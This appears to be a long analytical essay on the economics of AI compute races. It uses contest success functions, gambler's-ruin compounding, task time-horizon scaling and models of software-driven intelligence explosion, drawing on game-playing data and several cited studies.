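Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. According to *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, they have used it to model advertising, patent races, lawsuits, elections, wars and sport. The exponent measures how decisive spending is. The outcome approaches pure chance as the exponent nears zero, whatever the players spend, and whoever spends more becomes certain to win as it approaches infinity.

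Jia and colleagues also derive the formula from a model of luck, in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor and the better performance wins. If the random factors follow an exponential distribution, the exponent is 1, as in Christiano's toy model of Hex.

Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that the power form also follows from a short list of general properties, which Corchón reviews in *The theory of contests*. One is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves everyone's chances unchanged. This is hard to dispute when effort is measured in money, since the winner shouldn't depend on whether spending is counted in dollars or cents.

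The assumption that a fixed compute multiple gives a fixed edge can fail. If the curve flattens, as Houdini's does, a leader that scales up along with its opponent loses most of its edge even though its compute multiple stays the same.

### How much two equal rivals spend

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth V and pay the same price for compute. Let p be A's probability of winning. If A raises its spending by 1%, its odds rise by about α percent, and its probability of winning rises by about α × p × (1 − p) percentage points. That increase is worth α × p × (1 − p) × V/100, and it costs A a hundredth of what it already spends. A should keep adding money until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

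A's spending = α × p × (1 − p) × V

B's probability of winning is 1 − p, so the same steps give B the same formula. The two companies therefore spend equal amounts, and each wins half the time. That makes p × (1 − p) equal to 1/4, so each company spends α/4 of the prize.

Such an outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. The table applies the formula to a prize of $100 million. The first three exponents correspond to 70 Elo points per doubling of compute, the threshold of 120 points, and Jones's curve for Hex.

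| α | Each side spends | Both sides together | Expected profit per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | $14.5 million | $29 million | $35.5 million |
| 1.00 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 1.25 | $31.3 million | $62.5 million | $18.8 million |
| 2.00 | $50 million | $100 million | nothing |

The companies spend more on steeper curves because an edge is cheaper there, which gives each side more reason to seek one and to stop the other from getting it. They spend less on flatter curves, so diminishing returns save both of them money. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both had spent a tenth as much.

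Millner and Pratt tested the model in a 1989 laboratory experiment with a prize of $8. At an exponent of 1, the formula predicts that each player will spend $2, and the players spent $2.24 on average. At an exponent of 3, it predicts $6 each, or a combined 150% of the prize. The players spent $3.34 each, or a combined 84% of the prize.

Baye and colleagues explain the second result by showing that the α/4 rule breaks down above an exponent of 2. If both players followed it, each would expect to lose money and would rather bid nothing. But if one player bids nothing, the other can win with a tiny bid, so the first player has a reason to bid again. In equilibrium, both players randomize their bids, and their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average. The exponents that experimenters have measured for training compute in games are all below 2, so the α/4 rule applies to them.

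### When an edge is worth its price

In the table's first row, each company spends $14.5 million and has a 50% chance of winning. If A doubles its spending and B does not react, A's chance rises to 60%. Those ten percentage points are worth about $9.9 million but cost another $14.5 million, so A should not double its spending. A should not halve its spending either, because its chance would fall to 40% and it would lose $9.9 million to save $7.3 million.

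Steeper curves don't change this. At an exponent of 1.25, doubling spending from the equilibrium level costs another $31 million and raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20 million. The odds rise more than proportionally with compute at this exponent, but once the chance of winning reaches 10%, each added dollar raises it by less than the one before.

A large edge is worth buying when the rival spends very little compared with the value of the prize. For a $1 billion prize and an exponent of 0.58, by the spending formula, A should buy 10 to 1 odds only if B spends about $0.9 million, and those odds would cost A $48 million. At an exponent of 1.25, A should buy the same odds even if B spends $16 million, at a cost of about $100 million.

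A rival might spend so little because the prize is worth less to it. In equilibrium, each side's spending is proportional to the value it places on winning, so if A values the prize ten times as highly as B does, A spends ten times as much. At an exponent of 0.58, that gives A odds of only 3.8 to 1. To have 10 to 1 odds, A would have to value the prize 52 times as highly as B does.

If A pays half as much per unit of compute as B and both value the prize equally, they spend the same amount of money. A therefore gets twice as much compute, which gives it odds of 1.5 to 1. Better algorithms have a similar effect. Corchón proves that two contenders with equal costs and equal stakes make the same effort even if the contest favours one of them. A company whose private algorithms have the same effect as tripling its compute would therefore have odds of 1.9 to 1 at an exponent of 0.58 without outspending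 its rival.

Rich companies may also gain less from their wealth than expected. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into a fight, and that the richer side gains ground only when outspending its rival has a large enough effect on the outcome. On that argument, a flat compute curve gives a poorer company some protection.

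### What the equilibrium leaves out

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes the standard version of Tullock's game, in which players know everything relevant, care only about their expected profit, and bid simultaneously for one prize. The result that each side spends α/4 of the prize also requires exactly two players. With n equal players and an exponent α of up to 1, each spends α(n − 1)/n² of the prize, according to Corchón's formula. Five companies with an exponent of 0.58 would together spend 46% of the prize, compared with 29% for two. At an exponent of 1, five would spend 80%.

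Corchón notes that the probability of winning the single prize can also stand for a share of it, so the formula can describe a market divided between sellers. But the model assumes that spending only shifts those shares. A company with the second-best AI model may still have a useful product, and the companies' combined efforts may enlarge the market. When Corchón lets the prize grow with combined effort, everyone spends more. He distinguishes these contests, which a government might subsidise, from fights over a fixed prize, which it would stop.

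The formula also uses the same exponent for money as for compute, which is correct only if large and small buyers pay the same price per unit. If very large orders drive up the price of chips, doubling the budget less than doubles the compute, and the exponent for money is lower. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which applies Tullock's formula to attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, likewise separates money from AI use by measuring how intensively each side uses AI instead of how many dollars it spends. In its model, a defender's investment also gives the attacker more reason to invest, because there is more defence to wear down.

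Competition over several years can make the spending worse. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper about financial markets, models traders who choose how fast to increase their computing power and are rewarded partly for growing faster than the average. In the equilibrium where all choose the same growth rate, their relative positions stay the same. They end up poorer than if they had cooperated, partly because they pay for the compute and partly because everyone's existing trading signals lose value sooner. The paper calls this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. It suggests that machine learning raised spending on compute and data in trading without raising the informed traders' combined excess returns, but this is an interpretation of the market record that the theorem does not prove.

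### Falling prices and the moving frontier

Cheaper compute changes the analysis for both the fixed and the moving opponent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites research finding that the price performance of the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years. Together with better algorithms, this has made any fixed level of AI performance much cheaper to buy.

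In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They related the price of a run to the date and to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that cost $1,000 would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 after two years.

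Other estimates of the fall in price range up to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower partly because they count the tokens used, and newer reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many of them. The rate also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming results are less certain because they come from 19 models, compared with 93 for the science questions.

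To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of running them close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a price drop of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and produced more tokens as they reasoned. At a constant price per run, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast. Buyers who needed the best available performance paid more each year, even though they could get the previous year's performance at a steep discount.

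Tullock's model gives one reason why cheaper compute may not reduce what rivals spend. Each side's equilibrium spending depends on the prize and the exponent, not the price of compute. If that price halves, both companies spend the same amount, buy twice as much compute and keep the same odds. In the model, their spending rises only if the prize grows, the curve gets steeper or more rivals enter. The benchmark data are consistent with this but don't test it, because they show the cost of one benchmark run, not a company's total spending.

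### Lu's efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its training compute. These laws don't include the time and electricity that training takes, which depend on the chips, number format, software and model design. Lu argues that because returns diminish, progress becomes unaffordable unless efficiency keeps doubling.

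In Lu's model, a developer contributes the same physical resources every year while its efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, its total calculation, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2)

With no efficiency gains, ten years on a constant budget yield 11 times the starting amount of compute. At the scaling exponent Lu uses, that reduces the part of the loss that training can remove by 14%. If efficiency doubles every two years, the same budget yields 90 times the starting compute and reduces that part of the loss by 25%. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the figures are about 350 times and 31%.

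The differences would be larger for a game-playing program. If all of this compute went into training one program with an exponent of 0.58, its odds of beating a copy trained with the starting amount would be 4 to 1 without efficiency gains, 14 to 1 if efficiency doubled every two years, and 30 to 1 if it doubled every 16 months.

Lu takes the 16-month figure from a study of image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall, over about two years, in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a knowledge test, which works out at four doublings a year. Lu warns that the two figures measure different things. They support the claim that efficiency has improved quickly, but not a forecast that it will continue to. The word "requires" is a little strong, because a developer can spend more instead. Lu accepts that larger clusters and more power may provide part of the progress.

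The model does not include competitors. If every company's efficiency doubles, they all move the same distance along the curve and the odds between them do not change. A company gains a lead when it keeps an efficiency improvement to itself, and the lead lasts until others copy the improvement or find their own.

### What a four-month lead is worth

People usually describe leads in AI as lengths of time. Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. If both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and the follower is four months behind on the same curve, the leader has 5^(1/3), or about 1.7, times as much compute. At an exponent of 0.58, this gives the leader odds of about 1.4 to 1, or an expected score of 58%.

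The table converts three leads in the same way. The exponents come from games, so the odds are only illustrative. The game experiments don't show that language models follow the same curves, or that customers choose between companies at these odds.

| Lead | Compute ratio | Odds at α = 0.58 | Odds at α = 1 | Odds at α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
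| 1 year | 5 | 2.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 2 years | 25 | 6.5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 56 to 1 |

Raw compute probably understates the lead, because the follower also has to catch up on four months of better algorithms. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Redwood estimates, a four-month lead gives the leader about 2.5 times the follower's effective compute. At an exponent of 0.58, the leader's odds are 1.7 to 1, so the follower would still win more than a third of the contests.

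The follower also pays less for the same performance. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the price of running a model at a given score falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 in four months, so a customer who can wait that long may save about half. The leader's extra spending makes sense only if enough customers will pay to have that performance four months sooner, or if being first brings a longer-lasting advantage.

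The value of a time lead depends on how fast both sides' compute is growing. If compute grew only twofold a year, a four-month lead would give the leader 1.26 times its rival's compute, and its odds at an exponent of 0.58 would drop from 1.4:1 to 1.1:1. The leader would need to be about nine months ahead to match the odds that four months give it now.

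## What happens when a small edge is tested many times

Odds multiply along a ladder of increasingly strong players. They can also multiply when the same two players meet repeatedly, and this compounding raises the compute exponent. A lead of only 1.5 to 1 in a single contest can then decide the overall outcome.

### The gambler's ruin

The standard model is the gambler's ruin. Two sides each start with a stock of units, the winner of each round takes one unit from the loser, and play ends when one side has none left. Blaise Pascal posed a version of it to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Two players hold 12 tokens each and throw three dice. B takes a token from A when the dice total 11, which can happen in 27 ways, and A takes one from B when they total 14, which can happen in 15 ways. B's odds of winning each token are therefore 9 to 5. Pulskamp (2009), in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*,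 calculates B's odds of winning all the tokens as 9^12 to 5^12, or about 1,157 to 1.

The proof in Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, starts from what the first round can do. If a side wins each round with probability p and loses it with probability q, each further unit it holds adds q/p times as much to its chance of final victory as the unit before. When both sides start with N units, the first N steps take a side from certain ruin to its starting position, and the next N take it from there to certain victory. Each step in the second group adds (q/p)^N times as much as the matching step in the first. The first group adds up to the chance of winning and the second to the chance of losing, so

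odds over the whole struggle = (p/q)^N = (odds in one round)^N

On a log-linear curve, the odds in one round are the compute ratio raised to the power α, so the odds over the whole struggle are that ratio raised to the power N × α. The table applies this to a curve of 70 Elo points per doubling of compute.

| Units per side (N) | Exponent for the whole struggle | Odds with twice the rival's compute | Price of 10 to 1 odds | Average number of rounds at twice the compute |
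|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 to 1 | 52 times | 1 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 2.2 to 1 | 7.2 times | 4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 7.5 to 1 | 2.2 times | 19 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 56 to 1 | 1.5 times | 49 |
| 20 | 11.6 | about 3,200 to 1 | 1.2 times | 101 |

With ten units per side, one doubling of compute gives odds of 56 to 1. In a single contest, the same odds would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times the rival's compute. With two or more units per side, the exponent is above 1, so returns in odds no longer diminish. On a curve of only 14 points per doubling, that takes nine units per side.

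This is the strongest reply to the sceptical reading because it doesn't depend on how skill is measured. It also makes the race more expensive. In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals each spend α/4 of the prize, but this rule breaks down when the exponent α is above 2. This curve passes that exponent at four units per side. Beyond that point, the rivals' combined spending could equal most of the prize's value.

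The exponent rises only if the survivor takes everything. If customers pay for each round separately, a side with 1.5 to 1 odds in each round collects 60% of the money however many rounds there are. A best-of-49 match falls in between, with the stronger side winning about 92% of the time. That side wins 98% of the time in the struggle with ten units per side, which lasts 49 rounds on average.

### Reserves, luck and lasting edges

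The formula also assumes equal reserves. A side with 1.5 to 1 odds of winning each round that starts with 1 unit against 100 wins the struggle only about a third of the time, because it often loses its only unit in the first round. With 5 units it wins about 87% of the time, and with 10 about 98%.

The LibreTexts chapter *Gambler's Ruin* describes the extreme case of an "infinitely rich" opponent. Against such an opponent, a side without an edge is certain to be ruined, but a side with one unit and better than even odds in each round survives with probability 1 − 1/odds, by Sigman's formula. For 10 to 1 odds of surviving, it needs odds of 11 to 1 in each round. At 70 points per doubling, that takes about 62 times the rival's compute, compared with 52 times for 10 to 1 odds in a single contest, so repetition increases the compute needed by a side without reserves.

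A side may have to fund its reserves and its compute from the same money. If two equal sides have ten units each and one spends five of its units to double its compute, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 87%. If the doubling cost nine units instead, its chance would fall to about 34%.

Independence between rounds matters just as much. A trading program might win 60% of its rounds on average because it wins 80% in markets that suit it and 40% in markets that don't. If the two kinds of market are equally likely and each lasts for a whole struggle, the program nearly always wins in the first kind and nearly always loses in the second. With ten units per side, it wins only about 51% of struggles overall, compared with 98% if it had an independent 60% chance in every round.

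The edge also has to last. If the rival catches up after ten rounds, the leader has gained two units on average and holds about 12 of the 20. A side's chance of winning an even game equals its share of the units, so the leader's chance is 60%, no better than in a single round. A lead of a few months may cover thousands of trades but only one or two product launches. The edge could instead grow if the winner of each round spends its gains on more compute.

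### When the weaker side needs one success

Repetition helps the weaker side when it needs only one success. A defender with 100 to 1 odds against each attempted break-in has about an even chance of stopping all of 70 attempts. If each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo points, those odds require about 2,760 times the attacker's compute. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 70, the defender would need odds of about 7,000 to 1 on each attempt, which would take roughly 4 million times the attacker's compute.

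On this curve, the attacker gains more from extra attempts than from better ones. With 70 attempts, each at odds of 100 to 1 against, it has a 50% chance of at least one success. Doubling the compute behind each attempt raises that chance to 65%, while using the same extra compute to double the number of attempts raises it to 75%. If α were above 1, improving each attempt would be the better use of the compute.

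These figures again assume independent attempts. If every attempt relies on the same weakness and the defender has fixed it, the seventieth will fail just as the first did. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance of success than the figures above.

### Long tasks and the error rate per step

A long task in which any mistake is fatal puts an AI model in the defender's position. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 69 steps half the time, almost the same number as the break-ins that a defender with 100 to 1 odds can stop. For small error rates, the formula of Sinha and colleagues for this length simplifies to

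length = 0.69 / error rate per step

Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length, so an error rate of 0.5% gives about 138 steps. At high error rates, halving the rate more than doubles the length. For example, going from 40% to 20% raises it from about 1.4 to 3.1 steps.

Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can hide this growth. If the length starts at one step and doubles each year, accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% over five years. The yearly gain in accuracy shrinks from 21 percentage points to 2, even though the length keeps doubling.

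The length of task that can be completed grows only in proportion to the odds of getting a step right, so if those odds grow as compute to the power α, length does too. This mechanism therefore doesn't multiply the exponent as the gambler's ruin does. Long tasks are a good reason to measure reliability in odds instead of percentage points, but each extra unit of compute still adds less length than the last if α is below 1.

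The formula requires a constant, independent error rate and no recovery from mistakes. Neither condition held in the running-total experiments. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had the correct total less than half the time. To separate the effect of a model's earlier mistakes from that of a longer record, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

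The researchers found similar spirals in published failures of AI agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that spirals made up roughly 20% of the failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They concede that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. They also describe success in their own task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

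### Buying accuracy with votes

A developer can also reduce errors without training a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by applying the gambler's ruin to voting. The system splits a task into single steps and asks a language model for each step repeatedly, until one answer leads every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the odds of choosing correctly are the odds that a single vote is correct, raised to the power k.

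The system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them without an error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length.

The formula shows why this takes little compute. A model with a 1% error rate has essentially no chance of getting a million steps right if it samples each step once. If it instead samples each step until one answer leads by three votes, its chance is about 34%. With a four-vote lead, the chance is about 99%, and each step takes roughly four samples. Each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds of getting a step right by 99, so the margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

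Voting worked much less well for Sinha and colleagues. They gave one model enough parallel samples to match the number of tokens it would otherwise have used for reasoning, and majority voting improved its running totals only slightly. One likely reason is that the model usually failed when it had to add two numbers per turn without reasoning, and a correct answer loses the vote when a wrong one is more common. Meyerson and colleagues kept each step easy, gave the model only the information for that step, and threw out badly formatted answers because these often contain other mistakes. They also supplied the steps in advance, which nobody can yet do for most long projects.

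### Hilton's model of the hardest subtask

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In its tests, a model's chance of success falls along an S-curve as the logarithm of this time rises. Toby Ord explained the curve with the same idea as the formula for steps, using a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of the task.

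Jacob Hilton proposed an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He reasoned that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and that this subtask decides the outcome. He used Christiano's toy model of Hex with the task as the opponent, so the AI's chance of success equals its share of all the random draws. If the number of draws a task gets is proportional to its length, doubling the length halves the odds of success.

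The two models nearly agree on short tasks but differ greatly on long ones.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success under a constant hazard rate | Success under Hilton's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an AI would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts under a constant hazard rate and once in 11 under Hilton's model. Someone who can recognise a good result and discard the failures would find repeated attempts worthwhile under Hilton's model, but rarely under a constant hazard rate.

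Hilton checked his model against METR's fitted curves, in which the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length raised to a power, called the slope. His model predicts a slope of 1. The slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. Hilton expected slopes below 1 if human working time is a noisy measure of difficulty, because noise flattens the curve. The slope for people was only 0.56.

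Hilton thinks both models are incomplete. The constant hazard rate model leaves out recovery from small errors, while his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model a task as a series of subtasks of varying difficulty that the AI must pass, and said he expected a better model to replace his own eventually. Hilton considered the data too noisy to fit a combined version.

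### Time horizon against training compute

Neither model specifies how much compute a longer horizon takes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them helps separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms.

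On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and training data. They estimated the exponent at about 0.454. At that exponent, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

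The estimated exponent is below 1, so returns in task length diminish. But the evidence is thin. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The line also levelled off for the largest models, and a curve with a falling exponent fitted slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation.

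Their estimate of algorithmic progress is also less independent than it appears. They calculated how much effective compute the growth in horizons would require, then attributed whatever raw compute did not supply to better algorithms. This gives about 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The central figure matches an earlier estimate by other researchers, but the interval is too wide for the match to be very informative.

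In one forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. The model behind it assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute, so when compute growth halves, growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete halves too. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

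### Why horizons have grown faster than the error rate predicts

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving an error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. They derive this from the scaling law for loss by treating the error rate as roughly proportional to the part of the loss that training can remove. Since the horizon grows as the error rate falls, exponential growth in compute should produce exponential growth in horizons.

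The predicted shape is right, but the predicted speed is far too low. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes 2.8 years, so horizons should double about every 34 months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At that pace, horizons grow more than 300-fold in the time the theory predicts for one doubling.

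The table compares three relations between compute and horizon. The second growth rate, 15-fold a year, is Redwood Research's estimate for effective compute.

| Assumed relation | Compute needed to double the horizon | Doubling time at 5-fold growth a year | Doubling time at 15-fold growth a year | Annual growth needed for a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate follows the scaling law for loss | 90 times | 34 months | 20 months | about 730,000-fold |
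| Exponent from Whitfill and colleagues | 4.6 times | 11 months | 7 months | about 97-fold |
| Horizon proportional to compute | 2 times | 5 months | 3 months | 8-fold |

Only the last relation can produce a four-month doubling at either rate. Hilton's model implies this relation if an AI's draws grow in proportion to its compute, as they do in the toy model of Hex, but nobody has measured whether this holds for language models. With an exponent of 0.454 and fivefold annual growth in raw compute, a four-month doubling would require better methods to contribute another 20-fold a year, well above the central estimate of 3.5-fold.

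Training models to reason is probably a large part of the answer. In the single-turn version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, could carry out more than 100. That is at least a 25-fold gain in length, or more than four doublings. The scaling law for loss does not cover this kind of training or the extra inference compute that reasoning uses. The 0.454 exponent comes from Llama and Qwen models that did not have this training.

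The theory also doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug has made a mistake without failing the task, so its horizon can grow even if it makes first mistakes just as often. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's finding that extra inference compute brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure.

The recent speed-up is also a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' theory. They derived their power law from the observation that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, with horizons doubling every seven months. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, doubling every four months would require compute to grow about 17-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless something besides compute sped up.

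Some of the gap may come from measurement. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest models are near or beyond that limit. But even if time horizons doubled every seven months, as they did earlier, effective compute would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year under the scaling law for loss.

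## Whether the curve argues against fast self-improvement

Felten and Thorstad both used chess ratings to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. Felten also wrote his argument as an equation, so we can check how it changes when we measure skill in odds instead of Elo.

### Felten's growth equation

In the CITP post, Felten replaced compute with a machine's intelligence as the input, and the chess rating with its performance at designing other machines as the output. Each doubling of intelligence, I, then adds a fixed amount to the speed at which I grows. In suitable units,

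growth of I per unit of time = log(I)

Once intelligence, I, is large, its logarithm changes very slowly, so I grows almost linearly, with a gradually increasing slope. After a long time T, it reaches about T × log(T). With natural logarithms and a starting value of 2.7, intelligence reaches about 500 after 100 units of time and 1,170 after 200, so doubling the time multiplies intelligence by only 2.3.

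Felten thought exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. He had dismissed faster growth in an earlier post, arguing that the growth rate would never become infinite. But a growth rate can rise for years without becoming infinite, so growth could still be faster than exponential until some limit stops it.

### The same equation with odds

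Someone who measures skill in odds, as on the ExpElo scale, would replace the logarithm with a power:

growth of I per unit of time = I^β

If I starts at 1, the solution for any β other than 1 is

I = (1 + (1 − β) × t)^(1/(1 − β))

When β is below 1, I grows as a power of time, roughly t^2.4 at β = 0.58 (70 Elo points per doubling). At β = 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, I becomes infinite at t = 1/(β − 1), because the expression in brackets falls to zero.

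| Growth of I per unit of time | I after 1 unit | After 3 units | After 10 units | After 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + log(I) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 35 | about 620 |
| I^0.58 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 51 | about 7,700 |
| I | 2.7 | 20 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| I^1.25 | 3.2 | 256 | infinite from t = 4 | infinite |

(The first row adds 1 to Felten's logarithm because growth would otherwise start at zero.)

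Measuring skill in Elo therefore implies a different growth law from measuring it in odds. The choice has little effect on Felten's conclusion at the historical chess slope, because growth there is slower than exponential even when measured in odds. An explosion requires a slope above 120 Elo points per doubling of compute, such as the one Jones measured in Hex.

But neither growth law follows from chess. The left-hand side of the equation is the amount of progress researchers make per month, which game results don't measure. In a test by Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That gain equals 100 Elo points, or odds of 1.8 to 1. The model might speed up research a great deal if its winning decisions were much better, but hardly at all if they were barely better. As with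 Lewis's job applicants, we can't tell the size of the gap from the odds.

The equation also assumes that a designer of a given skill adds the same amount of intelligence per month no matter how far the field has advanced. If the easy improvements run out, progress slows for a reason the chess slope doesn't measure.

### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) brought chess into this debate before Felten did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he asked how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrated it with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled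 every two minutes.

"Logarithmic returns" can mean a complete halt or steady growth. One of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", starts from the same logarithm as Felten's model. A machine invests an amount of work w in improving itself and gets back log(w). It adds this return to its work and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 1,000, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In Felten's equation, however, the logarithm sets how much the machine gains in each unit of time instead of the total it can reach, so its intelligence grows without limit.

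Yudkowsky accepted that exponentially more compute brings linear gains in Elo for a fixed chess program, but noted that algorithms had recently improved much faster than hardware. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. At 70 points per doubling of compute, Deep Blue's program would need roughly 700 times Deep Rybka 3's compute to match its rating. This is a loose estimate, since ratings and operation counts from different machines are hard to compare.

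Yudkowsky listed chess among about a dozen facts about growth that supported different conclusions. Intel's research spending, for example, had grown exponentially, but the computing power of its chips had grown even faster. He concluded that no "single Grand Growth Rule" covers all these cases, and that nobody should pick one historical curve as the model for AI. He proposed explaining a chess program's strength by its compute and the total time engineers had spent on it.

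Felten's chess analogy lacks the feedback loop in this proposal. People wrote the programs on his graph, and their abilities stayed roughly constant. The programs got better at chess but not at writing chess programs, so we can't infer from the graph's straight line how progress would look with such a loop.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Moore's law. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe these numbers, but he did expect progress to accelerate in that case.

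Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns is much weaker than his criticism of simple extrapolation. It comes mainly from human evolution, where each advance in intelligence did not seem to take ten times as long as the one before. He called his summary of this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection, not engineering. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstract quantities that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

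### Software progress against research effort

Economists have since found a way to measure something close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research while hardware stays fixed, so progress can come only from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

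In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then speeds up, and if the pattern continues, the modeled efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

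Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows if it takes more. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, so acceleration requires r above 1.

Progress can still be fast while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in less than a year, a rate Forethought compares to the current pace of AI progress from all sources, including hardware. Felten's argument, even if correct, would therefore rule out an explosion but not a year of very rapid progress.

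### Returns to research in computer chess

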